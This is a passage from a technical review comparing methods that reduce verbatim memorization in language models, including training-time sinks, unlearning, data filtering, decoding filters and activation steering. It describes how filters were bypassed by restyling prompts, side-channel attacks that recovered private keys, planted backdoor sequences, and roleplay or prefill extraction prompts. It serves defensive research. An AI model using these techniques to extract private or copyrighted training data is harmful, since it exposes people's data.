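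One method, integrated gradients, removed the random strings with little harm to the rest of the model but was much less effective on the natural stories. The other, a form of pruning, damaged the model in both cases, and more so when the repeated text was natural. Ghosal and colleagues explain that a model can store a natural story partly by reusing what it knows about stories in general, so deleting the memory also deletes some of that knowledge. They proved that training favors such shared storage in a simplified two-layer network. The proof doesn't extend to real language models, but it is consistent with the experiment.

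This result also suggests that tests using random strings as stand-ins for private data can be misleading, because a method may delete such strings cleanly and still fail on ordinary prose.

Following earlier work on masking gradients, Ghosal and colleagues divided the neurons into two groups before training. Repeated passages changed only the first group and all other text changed only the second, so deleting the first group was meant to remove the memorized text. The second group learned less about language because the repeated passages did not change it. It also came to depend on the first group, since both were active whenever the model made a prediction. Deleting the first group therefore harmed the model, and the harm increased as training went on.

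MemSinks avoids both problems by letting part of the network learn from everything. In the main small experiment, it worked as follows:

1. In certain layers, 70% of the neurons were shared and active for every passage. The other 30% formed a pool of sinks.
2. Each passage had an identifying number, which switched on a fixed 30% of the pool. The other sinks stayed off.
3. Whenever the passage came up again, the same sinks switched on, and training adjusted them along with the shared neurons.
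4. After training, the researchers removed the whole pool and used only the shared neurons.

The method relies on forgetting. Between two appearances of a passage, the shared neurons train on a lot of other text, which tends to overwrite details specific to that passage but reinforces general patterns. The passage's own sinks are active less often, so they keep more of the details. When the passage returns, the sinks help the model predict it fairly well, so training is less likely to store it in the shared neurons again. Because different sinks are active for different passages, the shared neurons also can't come to depend on any particular set.

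After ordinary training, the model's loss on the repeated stories was close to zero. After training with MemSinks and removal of the pool, it was about 66% of the loss of a model that hadn't memorized them. Performance on new stories was about the same as after ordinary training. MemSinks also balanced forgetting against damage better than either method of deleting neurons from an ordinary model.

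The researchers then trained models with 360 million and 1.7 billion weights on 1 and 2 billion tokens, mostly web text with some repeated stories. Removing the sinks closed at least half of the gap in loss between repeated and new stories. After the removal, the models predicted new stories as well as or better than models that had seen each training story only once, so they kept the benefit of repetition. This could help developers who want to repeat scarce, high-quality text without having the model recite it.

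These losses show that a substantial trace remains in the shared neurons. If a model would give the tokens of an unseen story an average probability of 20%, a loss 66% as high on a repeated story corresponds to an average of about 35%. This is far too low to extract 50 tokens exactly, but it could be enough for membership inference, and some passages may be well above the average. Ghosal and colleagues measured only the loss and left adversarial extraction to future work.

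MemSinks also depends on giving every copy of a passage the same number. In tests, it worked well when repeated passages got the wrong number up to 10% of the time, but it isolated memorized text much less effectively when half the numbers were wrong. A developer training on web text would have to give the same number to every near-duplicate of a passage, and deduplication tools often get that kind of matching wrong. If each edition of a novel has its own number, each will use different sinks, and only the shared neurons will be trained on all of them.

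MemSinks is partly a pretraining intervention and partly a post-training one, since the developer prepares for the deletion during training and carries it out later. If the developer of an open model removes the sinks before release, an attacker who downloads the weights gets only the shared neurons and would have to rebuild the text from whatever traces those neurons hold. Removing the sinks only after a complaint has the same weakness as certified unlearning, since it doesn't affect copies that people have already downloaded.

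## Direct comparisons of training-time and post-training methods

Most of the experiments described so far compared modified training with ordinary training. Few researchers have tested training-time and post-training methods on the same models. In the broadest comparison, *Mitigating Memorization In Language Models* by Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues, the post-training methods did better. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found that data filtering did better than safeguards added after training. The two teams tested different methods against very different attackers, so both results can be right.

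### The TinyMem models

Sakarvadia and colleagues built TinyMem, a set of GPT-2-style models small enough to train repeatedly, with between 418,000 and 9.6 million weights. They trained some models to continue number sequences, such as one in which each number is seven times the previous one, modulo 20,134. They trained others on Wikipedia articles.

The team planted two kinds of altered sequence in the training data to tell memorization from good guessing. A noised sequence contains small random errors. For example, 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12, 14 might become 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 11, 14. Following the pattern would give 12, so a model that writes 11 has probably memorized the error. A backdoored sequence follows the pattern until a trigger appears, then repeats a single token. If the trigger is 10 and the repeated token is 2, the sequence becomes 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 2, 2.

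To measure memorization of the planted sequences, the researchers used the standard greedy test, usually with a 50-token prompt and a 50-token continuation.

### How the methods work

The team compared three regularizers, three kinds of fine-tuning and eleven unlearning methods. One of the regularizers, loss truncation, assumes that models memorize the examples they find hardest to predict, and it leaves those examples out:

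1. The program computes the loss for each sequence in a batch.
2. It discards the sequences with the highest loss, between 1% and 10% of the batch.
3. It updates the weights using only the rest.

Spectral norm regularization penalizes weights that make the network very sensitive to small differences in its input. Example-tied dropout gives each training example a few weights of its own and deletes them after training, an approach similar to MemSinks.

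The three fine-tuning methods all run for five passes with the ordinary loss and differ only in their data. One uses clean copies of the altered sequences, one uses the rest of the training set, and one uses both. The new training can overwrite what the model memorized, even though the loss has no term for forgetting.

All eleven unlearning methods try to find the parts of the network responsible for the memorized sequences and delete them. Five delete whole neurons and six delete individual weights. Most of them rank the neurons or weights by some simple measure, such as how strongly they respond to the memorized text. BalancedSubnet, one of five methods that the team invented, learns the ranking:

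1. The program gives every weight a random score.
2. It temporarily switches off a fixed share of the weights, choosing those with the highest scores.
3. It runs a mixture of memorized and ordinary sequences through what remains of the network and computes

λ × (loss on ordinary sequences) − (1 − λ) × (loss on memorized sequences)

4. It adjusts the scores, but not the weights themselves, to make this quantity smaller.
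5. After up to 20 passes, it permanently sets the highest-scoring weights to zero.

BalancedSubnet minimizes a loss that is low when the network predicts ordinary text well and memorized text badly. The setting λ, between 0.5 and 0.9, controls the balance between these two goals. An earlier version, Subnet, used only the memorized sequences. When Subnet removed backdoors from a math model, accuracy fell from 97% to 62%, while BalancedSubnet removed all the backdoors and kept accuracy at 97%.

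### Results on the small models

These results are for noised sequences in two four-layer models, one trained on multiplication and one on Wikipedia. The times for regularizers are the training time they added.

| Method | Math: memorized | Math: accuracy | Math: time | Wikipedia: memorized | Wikipedia: perplexity | Wikipedia: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7% | 97.0% | – | 13.1% | 56.9 | – |
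| Spectral norm | 0.05% | 96.8% | 14,469 s | 16.5% | 57.6 | 2,419 s |
| Loss truncation | 12.0% | 95.3% | 1,554 s | 12.9% | 57.3 | 11,811 s |
| Example-tied dropout | 0% | 41.6% | 5,081 s | 0% | infinite | 2,577 s |
| Fine-tuning, clean copies | 0% | 87.8% | 3 s | 0% | 74.8 | 5 s |
| Fine-tuning, other data | 0% | 97.0% | 25 s | 0% | 51.7 | 3,647 s |
| Fine-tuning, both | 0% | 97.0% | 27 s | 0% | 51.8 | 3,650 s |
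| BalancedSubnet | 0.06% | 96.1% | 6 s | 0% | 57.2 | 93 s |

Spectral norm regularization worked on the math model, where it added four hours to training, but not on the Wikipedia model. Example-tied dropout prevented memorization largely because it kept the model from learning anything else.

The regularizers also failed on backdoors in the math model. The Wikipedia results for backdoors are harder to interpret because the published table conflicts with the paper's conclusion that no regularizer worked. In the table, spectral norm regularization cuts memorization from 100% to 16.5% and improves perplexity. These figures are almost identical to the ones for noise, so they may be a copying error.

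BalancedSubnet was the only unlearning method that removed backdoors from the Wikipedia model, as none of the other ten removed more than 7% of them. BalancedSubnet took 15 minutes and raised perplexity from 63 to 72.

Fine-tuning on both kinds of data removed every planted sequence in all four tests, and it made the Wikipedia models better at predicting new text. On memorization and quality alone, it beat BalancedSubnet. Sakarvadia and colleagues reject it because it is slow. This objection is stronger for a large model, since five passes over its training data would take about five times as much compute as single-pass pretraining. They did not test whether a smaller sample of the data would be enough.

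### Results on larger models

The team then tried eight of the unlearning methods on Pythia models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion weights. They tested each model on 505 passages, giving it 32 tokens of each and checking the next 40. BalancedSubnet reduced the number of passages the smaller model completed from 270 to 46 in a minute and a half, and the number the larger model completed from 451 to 33 in about four minutes.

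Another method, Greedy, left only seven passages in the larger model, but it took ten hours and raised perplexity from 19.5 to 34.6. BalancedSubnet raised it to 22.7, which the researchers describe as close to the original. That seems generous, because by this measure the edited model did worse than the unedited model with 2.8 billion weights, which scored 22.0 on the same kind of text.

BalancedSubnet and Subnet deleted between about 2% and 10% of the Pythia models' weights, a large share for a few hundred short passages, while most of the other weight-based methods deleted less than 0.01%. Some of the damage may come from the overlap that Ghosal and colleagues described between memorized text and general knowledge.

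### How far the ranking goes

These results are good evidence that a general penalty on overfitting is a poor defense against memorization. This fits the earlier finding that GPT-2 memorized text while showing little overfitting. The results also count against the claim that intervening earlier is always better.

But the comparison left out the strongest pretraining methods. The paper mentions deduplication and the goldfish loss only as related work, and it does not test differentially private training. The Wikipedia experiment used 1,000 noised passages, some repeated up to 1,000 times, for a total of 277,750 copies. Removing exact duplicates would have changed the experiment completely, since only one copy of each passage would have remained.

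The post-training methods also used more information. BalancedSubnet starts with a list of the memorized sequences, whereas a regularizer uses no information about which text needs protection. Having such a list is realistic when a publisher complains about particular articles, but not when a developer wants to protect phone numbers that nobody has found yet. Hernández-Cano and colleagues give this limitation as one reason for using the goldfish loss in Apertus. Sakarvadia's team also tried up to 72 combinations of settings for BalancedSubnet but only three settings for each regularizer.

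The backdoor tests are weak evidence about recitation. The researchers tested the math models on sequences held out of training, so a model could succeed by learning the rule "after the trigger, repeat this number" without memorizing any particular sequence.

The comparison is also limited in scale, because the study did not test the regularizers or fine-tuning methods on Pythia. The small models made many more passes over their data than is usual in pretraining, up to 100 for noised Wikipedia text and 3,500 for noised math. A regularizer that fails under those conditions might do better when the model sees most text only once, though the study doesn't show that it would.

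The study tested extraction only by supplying a prefix of fixed length and reading the greedy continuation. It did not test repeated sampling, near-verbatim matching or further fine-tuning, so its ranking of the methods applies only to the weakest kind of deliberate extraction.

### Editing without a list

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, compared BalancedSubnet with an edit that doesn't need a list of passages. It relies on curvature, which is how sharply the loss changes as the weights move in a given direction. The edit works as follows:

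1. The program runs about 20 million tokens through the model and records the signals entering certain layers and the gradients coming back.
2. From these records, it estimates the curvature in each direction, averaged over all the text.
3. It splits each layer's weights into components and ranks them by curvature.
4. It keeps the top components until they account for 60% of the total curvature, and removes the rest.

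Components that many texts rely on have high average curvature. A component that helps with only one passage may matter a great deal for that passage but hardly affects the average, so it ranks near the bottom.

The team edited three of the 32 layers in OLMo 2 7B. They tested the edited model on memorized passages from its training data and on famous historical quotations, for which it had to supply the last eight tokens. They also tried a simpler edit that ranks components by size using singular value decomposition.

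| Method | Training passages completed | Quotations completed | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.0 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.6 |
| Curvature edit | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.8 |
| Size edit | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.5 |

This test used the half of the training passages that BalancedSubnet had not trained on. BalancedSubnet still stopped the model from completing 94% of them, so it must have disrupted something that the model also uses to recite passages outside the half BalancedSubnet trained on. The effect carried over much less well to quotations.

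Merullo and colleagues count the loss of quotations as a success. A developer who wants to suppress as much recitation as possible would agree, but one who wants to remove a single book would prefer a method that preserves quotations such as the Gettysburg Address. The curvature edit's advantage over BalancedSubnet was also smaller in a model with 1 billion weights, which still recited 27.7% of quotations after the curvature edit and 57.0% after BalancedSubnet. Perplexity in that model was slightly worse with the curvature edit.

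The curvature edit damaged some abilities much more than others. The 7-billion-parameter model kept at least 95% of its performance on logical reasoning, but only 66–74% on arithmetic and 74–86% on questions it had to answer from memory. In one word problem, its reasoning was the same as before the edit, but it added 20, 80 and 160 and got 220 instead of 260. It also forgot rare facts far more than common ones. Accuracy on the least common kinds of fact, such as who runs a company, fell by as much as 78%. Differentially private training has a similar weakness.

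This study went a little beyond ordinary prefix prompting by changing the position of the prompt, which raised the average length of exact match from 4.6 to 9.8 tokens after BalancedSubnet and from 6.6 to 13.3 after the curvature edit. Both averages are still well below 50 tokens, and below the 35 that earlier researchers reported for a gradient-based unlearning method under the same kind of test. The results varied widely between passages, however, so some matches were probably much longer than the average. Merullo and colleagues do not claim to have removed the memorized text completely, and they expect that further training could bring some of it back.

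*Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) supports their caution. It tested the editing method MEMIT on a small model that had memorized nine sequences. The edit made the memorized text about 10,000 times less likely and raised perplexity by a third. But a probe, a simple classifier that reads the network's internal signals, could detect the memorized sequences exactly as well as before. This shows that an edit can almost eliminate recitation and still leave a clear trace in the network, though it doesn't prove that an attacker could recover the text, because the probe recovered none.

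Other researchers have tried removing attention heads, the parts of the network that determine which earlier tokens influence the next one. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) reports that memorization fell when they pruned heads that contributed little to predicting Wikipedia text, and that the models predicted such text at least as well as before. Removing heads at random could also reduce memorization, but it badly damaged the models.

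### Unlearning in Hubble

None of these editing tests on large models included the most useful comparison, a model trained on the same data without the memorized text. The Hubble experiment's standard models provide this comparison. They were trained without the inserted passages, so they show what perfect unlearning should achieve.

Wei and colleagues applied three unlearning methods to the 8-billion-parameter version trained on 500 billion tokens. Two of them, RMU and representation rerouting, change the network's internal activations on the unwanted text. The third, SatImp, adjusts all the parameters and gives some tokens more influence than others. They tested each method on passages from little-known books and on invented biographies.

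The researchers took items that the model had seen 256 times and split them in half. The unlearning methods had to remove one half and leave the other intact. A third group, which the model had never seen, showed whether unlearning damaged its handling of similar new text. For the books, the researchers measured how probable the model found each passage. For the biographies, they checked whether the model could pick out the correct personal detail given the preceding text.

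No method reached the target under any setting tested, though SatImp came closest. All three moved the model towards the one that had never seen the text, but they also made it worse on the half it was supposed to keep and on the unseen items. These runs used general Wikipedia text as the example of what to preserve during unlearning. When the half to be kept was used instead, the overall pattern was the same, and RMU and representation rerouting did worse.

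This test is more demanding than Sakarvadia's because it checks for damage to closely related text, which general perplexity could easily miss. For example, a developer who removes one author's novels might not notice that the model has become worse at other authors' novels. The test is also a hard case, since few private documents appear 256 times, and the methods might be more precise with text the model had memorized less strongly.

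Leaving the passages out before training meets the target by definition if the filter catches every copy. In Hubble, exclusion therefore has a clear advantage over these three unlearning methods, but Hubble doesn't compare them with deduplication or the goldfish loss. The unlearning tests also used only the model's probabilities and choices. They didn't try to recover the text, which relearning attacks have done with other unlearned models.

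### Filtering and later safeguards under attack

Of the researchers discussed here, only O'Brien and colleagues tested a pretraining method and post-training methods against the same fine-tuning attacks. They wanted to keep an open-weight model from acquiring biological knowledge that could help someone make a weapon.

One research team trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. For some models, the team first removed documents containing two or more terms from a list, about 8% of the pretraining documents. A more selective version of the filter used a small classifier to re-examine flagged documents in the last part of training. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training, and the team saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

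For comparison, they applied circuit breaking, the same technique as Hubble's representation rerouting, to the model trained on unfiltered data. Circuit breaking trains small additions to the network that scramble its internal response to unwanted material. They also tried a stronger version, which trains the safeguard while an adversary tampers with the network's internal signals.

Before any tampering, filtering the pretraining data and circuit breaking, a post-training method, were about equally effective. Circuit breaking did slightly better on multiple-choice questions, and filtering did slightly better when the model had to judge each answer separately. When attacked by researchers with access to the weights, filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of the relevant biology, more than ten times as much as the post-training safeguards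 could withstand. Ordinary fine-tuning on Wikipedia text undid circuit breaking but did not give the filtered models the missing knowledge.

A filtered model could still use a passage containing the answer if the attacker put one in the prompt. Circuit breaking made this harder, and the two methods worked better together than either did alone. None of the models withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with such a passage.

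This is strong evidence about knowledge of a subject, but it may not carry over to verbatim text. Fine-tuning a model on biology papers teaches it biology, so the test measures how quickly a model without that knowledge learns it. An attacker who wants the text of a private email usually doesn't have it to train on. The Wikipedia result is closer to this case because the attacker supplied nothing about the subject and the post-training safeguard still failed.

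The filter was also very broad. It could discard every document that mentioned certain terms, including harmless documents, and still leave a useful model. Doing the same for a famous novel would mean deleting every document that names its characters. A narrower filter might leave quotations and near-duplicates behind, as the weaker filters did in Liu and colleagues' deletion experiment.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works best for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, and less well for general tendencies such as rudeness. The content of a distinctive private document is more specific than a branch of biology and appears in fewer documents, so there is some reason to expect filtering to work at least as well for it.

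## Tests of output filters, decoding rules and activation steering

Developers can also intervene while a model is generating text, without changing its weights, by blocking certain outputs, mixing in a second model's predictions or adjusting the network's internal signals. These measures are inexpensive and can be added to a finished model soon after a complaint arrives, but they guard against the model reproducing memorized text only while they are running.

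### Memory-free decoding

The simplest output filter waits for the model to finish, compares the output with the training data and discards it if it matches. When a model is very confident in a memorized passage, it may produce the same passage on every attempt, so the user gets nothing. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense*, proposed checking each token instead. Their method, memory-free decoding or MemFree, works as follows:

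1. Before release, a program goes through the training data and stores every run of ten tokens that occurs at least ten times.
2. During generation, the program takes the model's most probable next token, joins it to the nine tokens before it, and looks up the resulting run of ten.
3. If the run is in the store, the program sets that token's probability to zero and tries the next most probable one.
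4. Otherwise it adds the token to the output and moves on.

The store is a Bloom filter, a compact table of ones and zeros. To add a run, the program uses seven hash functions to compute seven positions in the table, then sets those positions to one. To look up a run, it checks the run's seven positions. If any of them is zero, the run was never stored. If all are one, it probably was, although other runs may have set the same positions. The filter therefore never misses a stored run, and with the team's settings it gave a false match about 1% of the time. It took up 1.6 gigabytes for The Pile, which is about 800 gigabytes of text. Storing every ten-token run, including those that occur once, would have taken 40.5 gigabytes.

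The team tested MemFree on GPT-Neo models with greedy decoding, using a sample of 30,000 passages that overrepresented repeated text. Without MemFree, the 6-billion-parameter model completed more than 12,000 of them exactly. With MemFree, it completed four, all of which were missing from the filter because they occurred fewer than ten times in the training data.

Near-verbatim copying fell much less. The researchers measured it with BLEU, which scores two texts from 0 to 1 based on the runs of one to four words they share. Under MemFree, the average score stayed around 0.6 at every model size. The researchers treated 0.75 as clear evidence of memorization, so this average suggests that many outputs were still close to the original.

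This happens because after one token is changed, the next nine runs also contain it, so they usually don't match anything and the model can go back to reciting. Most 50-token outputs needed fewer than five changes, typically a misspelling, different punctuation or "&" for "and". If the rest of the output is intact, it would still count as extracted under the five-edit measure described earlier. The result is also a reason for caution about the goldfish loss at low drop rates, because the models in this test often recovered from a wrong token.

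The filter can also block legitimate text. Ippolito and colleagues checked the reference answers of standard benchmarks and found at least one blocked run in 1.1% of answers on a reading test, 18.5% of news summaries and 86.8% of scientific abstracts. Many of the matches in the abstracts were probably false. A 200-token text contains 191 ten-token runs, so a 1% false-positive rate gives it an 85% chance of at least one false match. Other matches were real but harmless, such as the full names of US laws. The rate was highest, at 99.6%, on a Russian test, because the tokenizer splits Russian into such small pieces that ten tokens may cover only a few words.

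None of this constrains someone who has downloaded the weights. That person can run the model without the lookup and recover all 12,000 passages.

### Changes of style

A user can also get past an exact filter by changing only the prompt. In 2022, GitHub's coding assistant Copilot had an optional filter that suppressed suggestions matching about 150 characters of public code. When Ippolito and colleagues gave Copilot the beginning of a well-known function from the video game Quake, it stopped, as intended. When they made superficial changes to the formatting or variable names, Copilot wrote out the whole function in the new style.

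Even when prompted with ordinary passages from public code, Copilot occasionally changed a capital letter, altered the spacing or made a small mistake, and the rest of the memorized code then passed the filter.

The team made similar changes to prompts for GPT-3 and Google's PaLM, which had no such filter, to see whether a filter would have been enough to block memorized text. The newer of two GPT-3 versions continued 30 of 42 software licenses almost word for word when prompted with the normal text, 25 when the prompt was in lower case and 13 when it was in capitals. The output followed the style of the prompt, so a filter looking for the original characters would have missed the lower-case and capitalized copies.

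A filter can ignore differences in capitalization and spacing, but a developer can't list every way of disguising a text. Ippolito and colleagues expected filtering to get harder as models improve, because a more capable model can apply a more elaborate disguise while still reproducing the memorized text.

### What a filter gives away

Companies rarely describe their filters in detail, but users can observe part of Google's. When Gemini 2.5 Pro begins to reproduce certain books, the system may return an empty response with the stop reason "RECITATION", the book's title, and a start and end position. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, got such responses for *The Kite Runner*, *Sapiens* and *Twilight*, among others. They conclude that Google keeps copies of these books in the systems that run Gemini, but the responses don't prove that it stores readable copies.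 Google must have some kind of index, since a Bloom filter alone could not supply a title, but an index of hashed fragments labeled by book might be enough.

The filter kept working after the researchers fine-tuned Gemini through Google's service, which is an advantage over alignment training, since fine-tuning can undo that. The filter lowered some of their extraction scores, though Gemini still reproduced 41.6% of *Sapiens* in stretches of more than 50 words. A customer can't switch off a filter that runs on Google's servers, but anyone who obtained the weights could run the model without it.

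Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues (2023) showed in *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* that a filter can also reveal what was in the training data. If a system blocks every exact match, any text it produces was not in the data. Copilot's users could turn its filter on and off, so the team could compare the two settings. They tested code added to a popular project on different dates. With the filter on, Copilot could produce all the code added after October 2021, so the team inferred that its training data ended around then.

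When the filter is always on, an attacker can test whether a text was in the training data by putting it in the prompt and asking the system to copy it. Capable models do this easily, so a failure suggests that the filter blocked the output. An attacker who knows how a secret begins can then guess the rest and see which guesses the filter blocks. Debenedetti and colleagues used this kind of attack to recover private cryptographic keys from a public model's training data. The attack works even if the model has not memorized the keys, in which case the filter leaks data that the model alone would not.

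MemFree, as tested, would largely avoid this problem because a private key is unlikely to occur ten times. But the same threshold lets through passages that occur fewer than ten times, so a developer has to choose between the two risks. Releasing a filter with an open-weight model would be worse, because an attacker could query the filter directly, as fast as their hardware allows, and also run the model without it.

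Pretraining measures can have similar side effects. Debenedetti and colleagues showed that an attacker who plants a near-copy of a text in the training data can use deduplication to infer whether the original is there. If the near-copy is removed, the original was probably present. Deduplicating before differentially private training can therefore invalidate the usual privacy guarantee. They still recommend deduplication because repeated text leaks so much more, and because most attackers can't plant text in the training data.

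### Combining two models

Some decoding rules work without a list of protected text by combining the main model with a second one that is less likely to have memorized the same passages. CP-Fuse (2025) uses two models trained on separate parts of the data and chooses probabilities that stay close to both, so the output is unlikely to reproduce a passage that only one of them has memorized. TokenSwap (2025) takes the probabilities of common words, such as "the", from a small model and leaves the large model's other probabilities unchanged.

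He, Hayase and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Decoding*, pair a large "risky" model with a small "safe" one trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text. For each next token, the program computes

p(token) ∝ safe(token)^w × risky(token)^(1−w)

and rescales the results to add up to one. At w = 0 the output comes entirely from the risky model, and at w = 1 entirely from the safe one. The program sets w as follows:

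1. It first checks the prompt for tokens that the risky model finds far more probable than the safe model does. These suggest memorized text, so it starts with a smaller allowance for departing from the safe model.
2. At each step, it adds a fixed amount to the allowance and chooses the smallest w that keeps the departure within it. It measures the departure by Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(p/safe) under the combined probabilities.
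3. It carries any unused allowance forward to later tokens.

Starting cautiously makes sense because, in the team's tests, copying usually began early in the output. The limit on total divergence also makes the method near access-free, though in a weaker sense than defined earlier, because the limit applies to an average over possible outputs.

The strength of the guarantee depends on the allowance. Suppose the safe model gives the tokens of a novel a geometric average probability of 5%. Reciting 200 of them with certainty would use about 600 units of divergence, measured with natural logarithms. With an allowance of one unit per token, or 200 in total, the guarantee still permits recitation about a third of the time. At three units per token, it doesn't limit recitation at all. He and colleagues tried settings from 0.1 to 20, so for many of these settings, evidence of protection has to come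 from experiments.

They prompted models with excerpts from 16 novels still under copyright and combined six measures of copying into one score. They then looked for settings that closed at least 75% of the gap between the risky model and the safe one. These are the best results at that level for Llama 3.1 70B paired with TinyComma, a safe model with 1.8 billion weights:

| Method | Correct claims in biographies | Fluency (1–5) | Time per token, relative to Llama alone |
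|---|---|---|---|
| Safe model alone | 9% | 3.0 | – |
| MemFree | 37% | 3.2 | 1.0 |
| CP-Fuse | 20% | 3.2 | 1.3 |
| TokenSwap | 44% | 3.8 | 1.3 |
| Anchored Decoding | 53% | 4.0 | 1.1 |

Anchored Decoding also preserved the most factual accuracy in the other five model pairs, while MemFree did not reach the 75% level in any of them. Instructing the models not to output copyrighted text had little effect.

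The comparison is somewhat unfair to the older methods. CP-Fuse is meant for two equally capable models trained on separate data, but the team gave it the same unequal pair. MemFree checked outputs against a single retrieved passage instead of the whole training set. The copying scores are averages, so outputs could still copy a few passages almost intact at the 75% level.

The method also can't protect text that the safe model has memorized, such as public-domain books. An attacker who controls the software can bypass the protection entirely by loading the large model alone.

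### Gated Subspace Steering

Activation steering works inside the network. As a model processes a token, each layer passes on a long list of numbers called the hidden state, and steering changes some of those numbers. Doing so at every token tends to damage ordinary text. Zhang, Shang and Li (2026), in *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens*, therefore developed Gated Subspace Steering, which steps in only when the hidden state suggests that the model may be drawing on memorized text. In its basic form, it has three parts:

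1. The probe is a fixed direction, u. Multiplying the hidden state h by it gives a single number, u·h.
2. The gate compares the size of that number with a threshold. The researchers usually set the threshold so that about 10% of positions in a calibration text exceed it.
3. If the number exceeds the threshold, the correction replaces h with h − β(u·h)v, where v is a second fixed direction and β controls the strength. Otherwise h stays the same.

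The researchers find the two directions by comparing the model with a reference that has had less exposure to the text, such as an early checkpoint. If the training data contain "Alice's phone number is 555-0142", both models will assign a high probability to the word "is", but only the fully trained one will do so for the digits. The researchers then calculate the u and v that most reduce the probability of tokens like these digits, while limiting how strongly the probe responds elsewhere. This calculation requires no further training.

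On Pythia 6.9B, steering reduced the share of test passages that the model recited exactly from 89.3% to 7.0%, but raised perplexity from 19.5 to 29.2. In the same comparison, the model still recited 86.7% of the passages after BalancedSubnet, which edits the model's weights. In Sakarvadia and colleagues' earlier test of BalancedSubnet on the same model, that share was only 6.5%, with a perplexity of 22.7. By their figures, editing the weights suppressed about as much text as steering and did less harm to the model.

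Many near-copies also remained. In a test on Pythia 2.8B, exact recitation fell from 46.1% to 8.9%, but the share of outputs that matched only loosely fell less, from 42.2% to 34.1%.

Repeated personal details were harder to suppress. The team fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B on data that included 100 invented customer records. When each record appeared three times, strong steering cut the share they could extract in full from 77% to 1%, but accuracy on math problems dropped from 61% to 22%. When each appeared eight times, the same steering left 84% of the records extractable, along with every email address. Steering only after two high probe readings in a row did less damage, but it left 35% of the records extractable at three copies and all of them at eight.

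Zhang and colleagues also tested an attacker who uses the first half of each of 145 passages to make eight attempts at extracting the rest. Without steering, the model produced an output that shared at least half its tokens with the original for 54% of the passages. With steering, it did so for none. But no attempt produced an exact match even without steering, so the test is weak evidence about verbatim extraction. Zero successes in 145 passages is also consistent with a true rate of up to 2.5%.

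In five other reported attack settings, steering reduced the success rate from 10–19% to 5–9%. These settings were chosen from a larger set because steering had helped in them, so the figures can't show how well it works in general.

Someone running the model can skip the correction, since the weights are unchanged. A developer might prevent this by removing the gate, because an ungated correction placed just before a linear step in the network is equivalent to a small change in the weights, which the developer could make before release. But the gate limits the damage to ordinary text, and removing it raised perplexity by 2.4 to 4.1 points on the TinyMem language model. The edited weights might also be vulnerable to the fine-tuning attacks that have undone other post-training changes.

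### Nullify

Zhai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nullify*, use steering to suppress facts instead of passages. Nullify acts once per prompt, before the model starts its answer. In each of ten layers, it reads the hidden state at the last token of the prompt and uses it to change the hidden state at every position t:

h_t ← h_t + αΔP h_last

The matrix P removes the main directions found in prompts that the developer wants to leave alone, so the correction is close to zero for those prompts. The matrix Δ turns what remains into the average difference between the hidden state for a memorized answer and the one for "I don't know". The strength α is negative, so the correction pushes the model away from the memorized answer and towards "I don't know".

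The main test used a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights, fine-tuned on 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. The goal was to make the model forget some of these authors. A second model, fine-tuned without them, served as the retrained model. Nullify matched the retrained model's score for general usefulness.

The researchers then tried about 11,200 adversarial prompts of six kinds, plus a separate set of ordinary questions. The table shows the share of outputs that contained the exact answer:

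| Kind of prompt | Unprotected | Retrained | Nullify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting the answer for the model | 0.633 | 0.087 | 0.222 |
| Roleplay | 0.434 | 0.071 | 0.111 |
| Giving examples of answered questions | 0.388 | 0.074 | 0.014 |
| Supplying part of the answer | 0.202 | 0.042 | 0.065 |
| Conversation over several turns | 0.405 | 0.085 | 0.128 |
| Filling a blank or multiple choice | 0.285 | 0.210 | 0.030 |
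| Average of the six | 0.391 | 0.095 | 0.095 |
| Plain question | 0.975 | 0.085 | 0.253 |
| Reworded question | 0.478 | 0.128 | 0.218 |

The equal averages are misleading because Nullify leaked more than the retrained model in four of the six categories, at nearly twice the rate on average, and much less in the other two. The retrained model scored high on multiple choice, probably because it could guess, and Nullify suppressed even correct guesses. This lowers Nullify's average without making the other attacks less effective.

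Direct questions caused more leaks than any of the attacks. They also worked best on the unprotected model, which gave the answer 97.5% of the time when asked directly and at most 63.3% of the time under attack, so the adversarial prompts were a fairly easy test. When asked directly, Nullify leaked about three times as often as the retrained model.

The results also may not apply to long passages memorized in pretraining, because the model learned the facts through fine-tuning and the answers were short. Zhai and colleagues did not test attackers who adapt to the method or who can inspect or disable it. The matrices are separate from the weights, so an attacker who runs the model can leave them out and recover the version that answered 97.5% of the plain questions.

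## Tests of unlearned models

Unlearning changes the model's weights, so someone who downloads the model has no filter or steering step to switch off. They can still try to recover the unlearned material from the new weights. Researchers have attempted this with prompts, repeated sampling, probes of the network's internal signals, further training and rounding the weights. Most of their tests check whether facts can be recovered, and far fewer check for verbatim text.

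### How the main methods work

Most unlearning methods fine-tune the model on a forget set of material to remove and a retain set of examples of what the model should keep. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reviews more than 180 papers and finds that the training objectives vary far more than in ordinary training.

Gradient ascent is the simplest objective. It reverses ordinary training by changing the weights to increase the loss on the forget set. A common version called gradient difference, or GradDiff, also trains on the retain set to limit the damage. It minimizes

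L_retain(θ) − L_forget(θ)

Gradient ascent lowers the log-probability of a passage, which has no lower limit, so training can keep changing the model long after it has stopped reciting the text. When *Probe-Geometry Alignment* tried plain gradient ascent on a Pythia model with 70 million weights, perplexity on other text rose from 191 to about 10,200, which left the model useless.

Negative preference optimization, or NPO, pushes less as the text becomes less probable. For a forget-set passage y, it minimizes

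(2/β) × log[1 + (f(y) ÷ f₀(y))^β]

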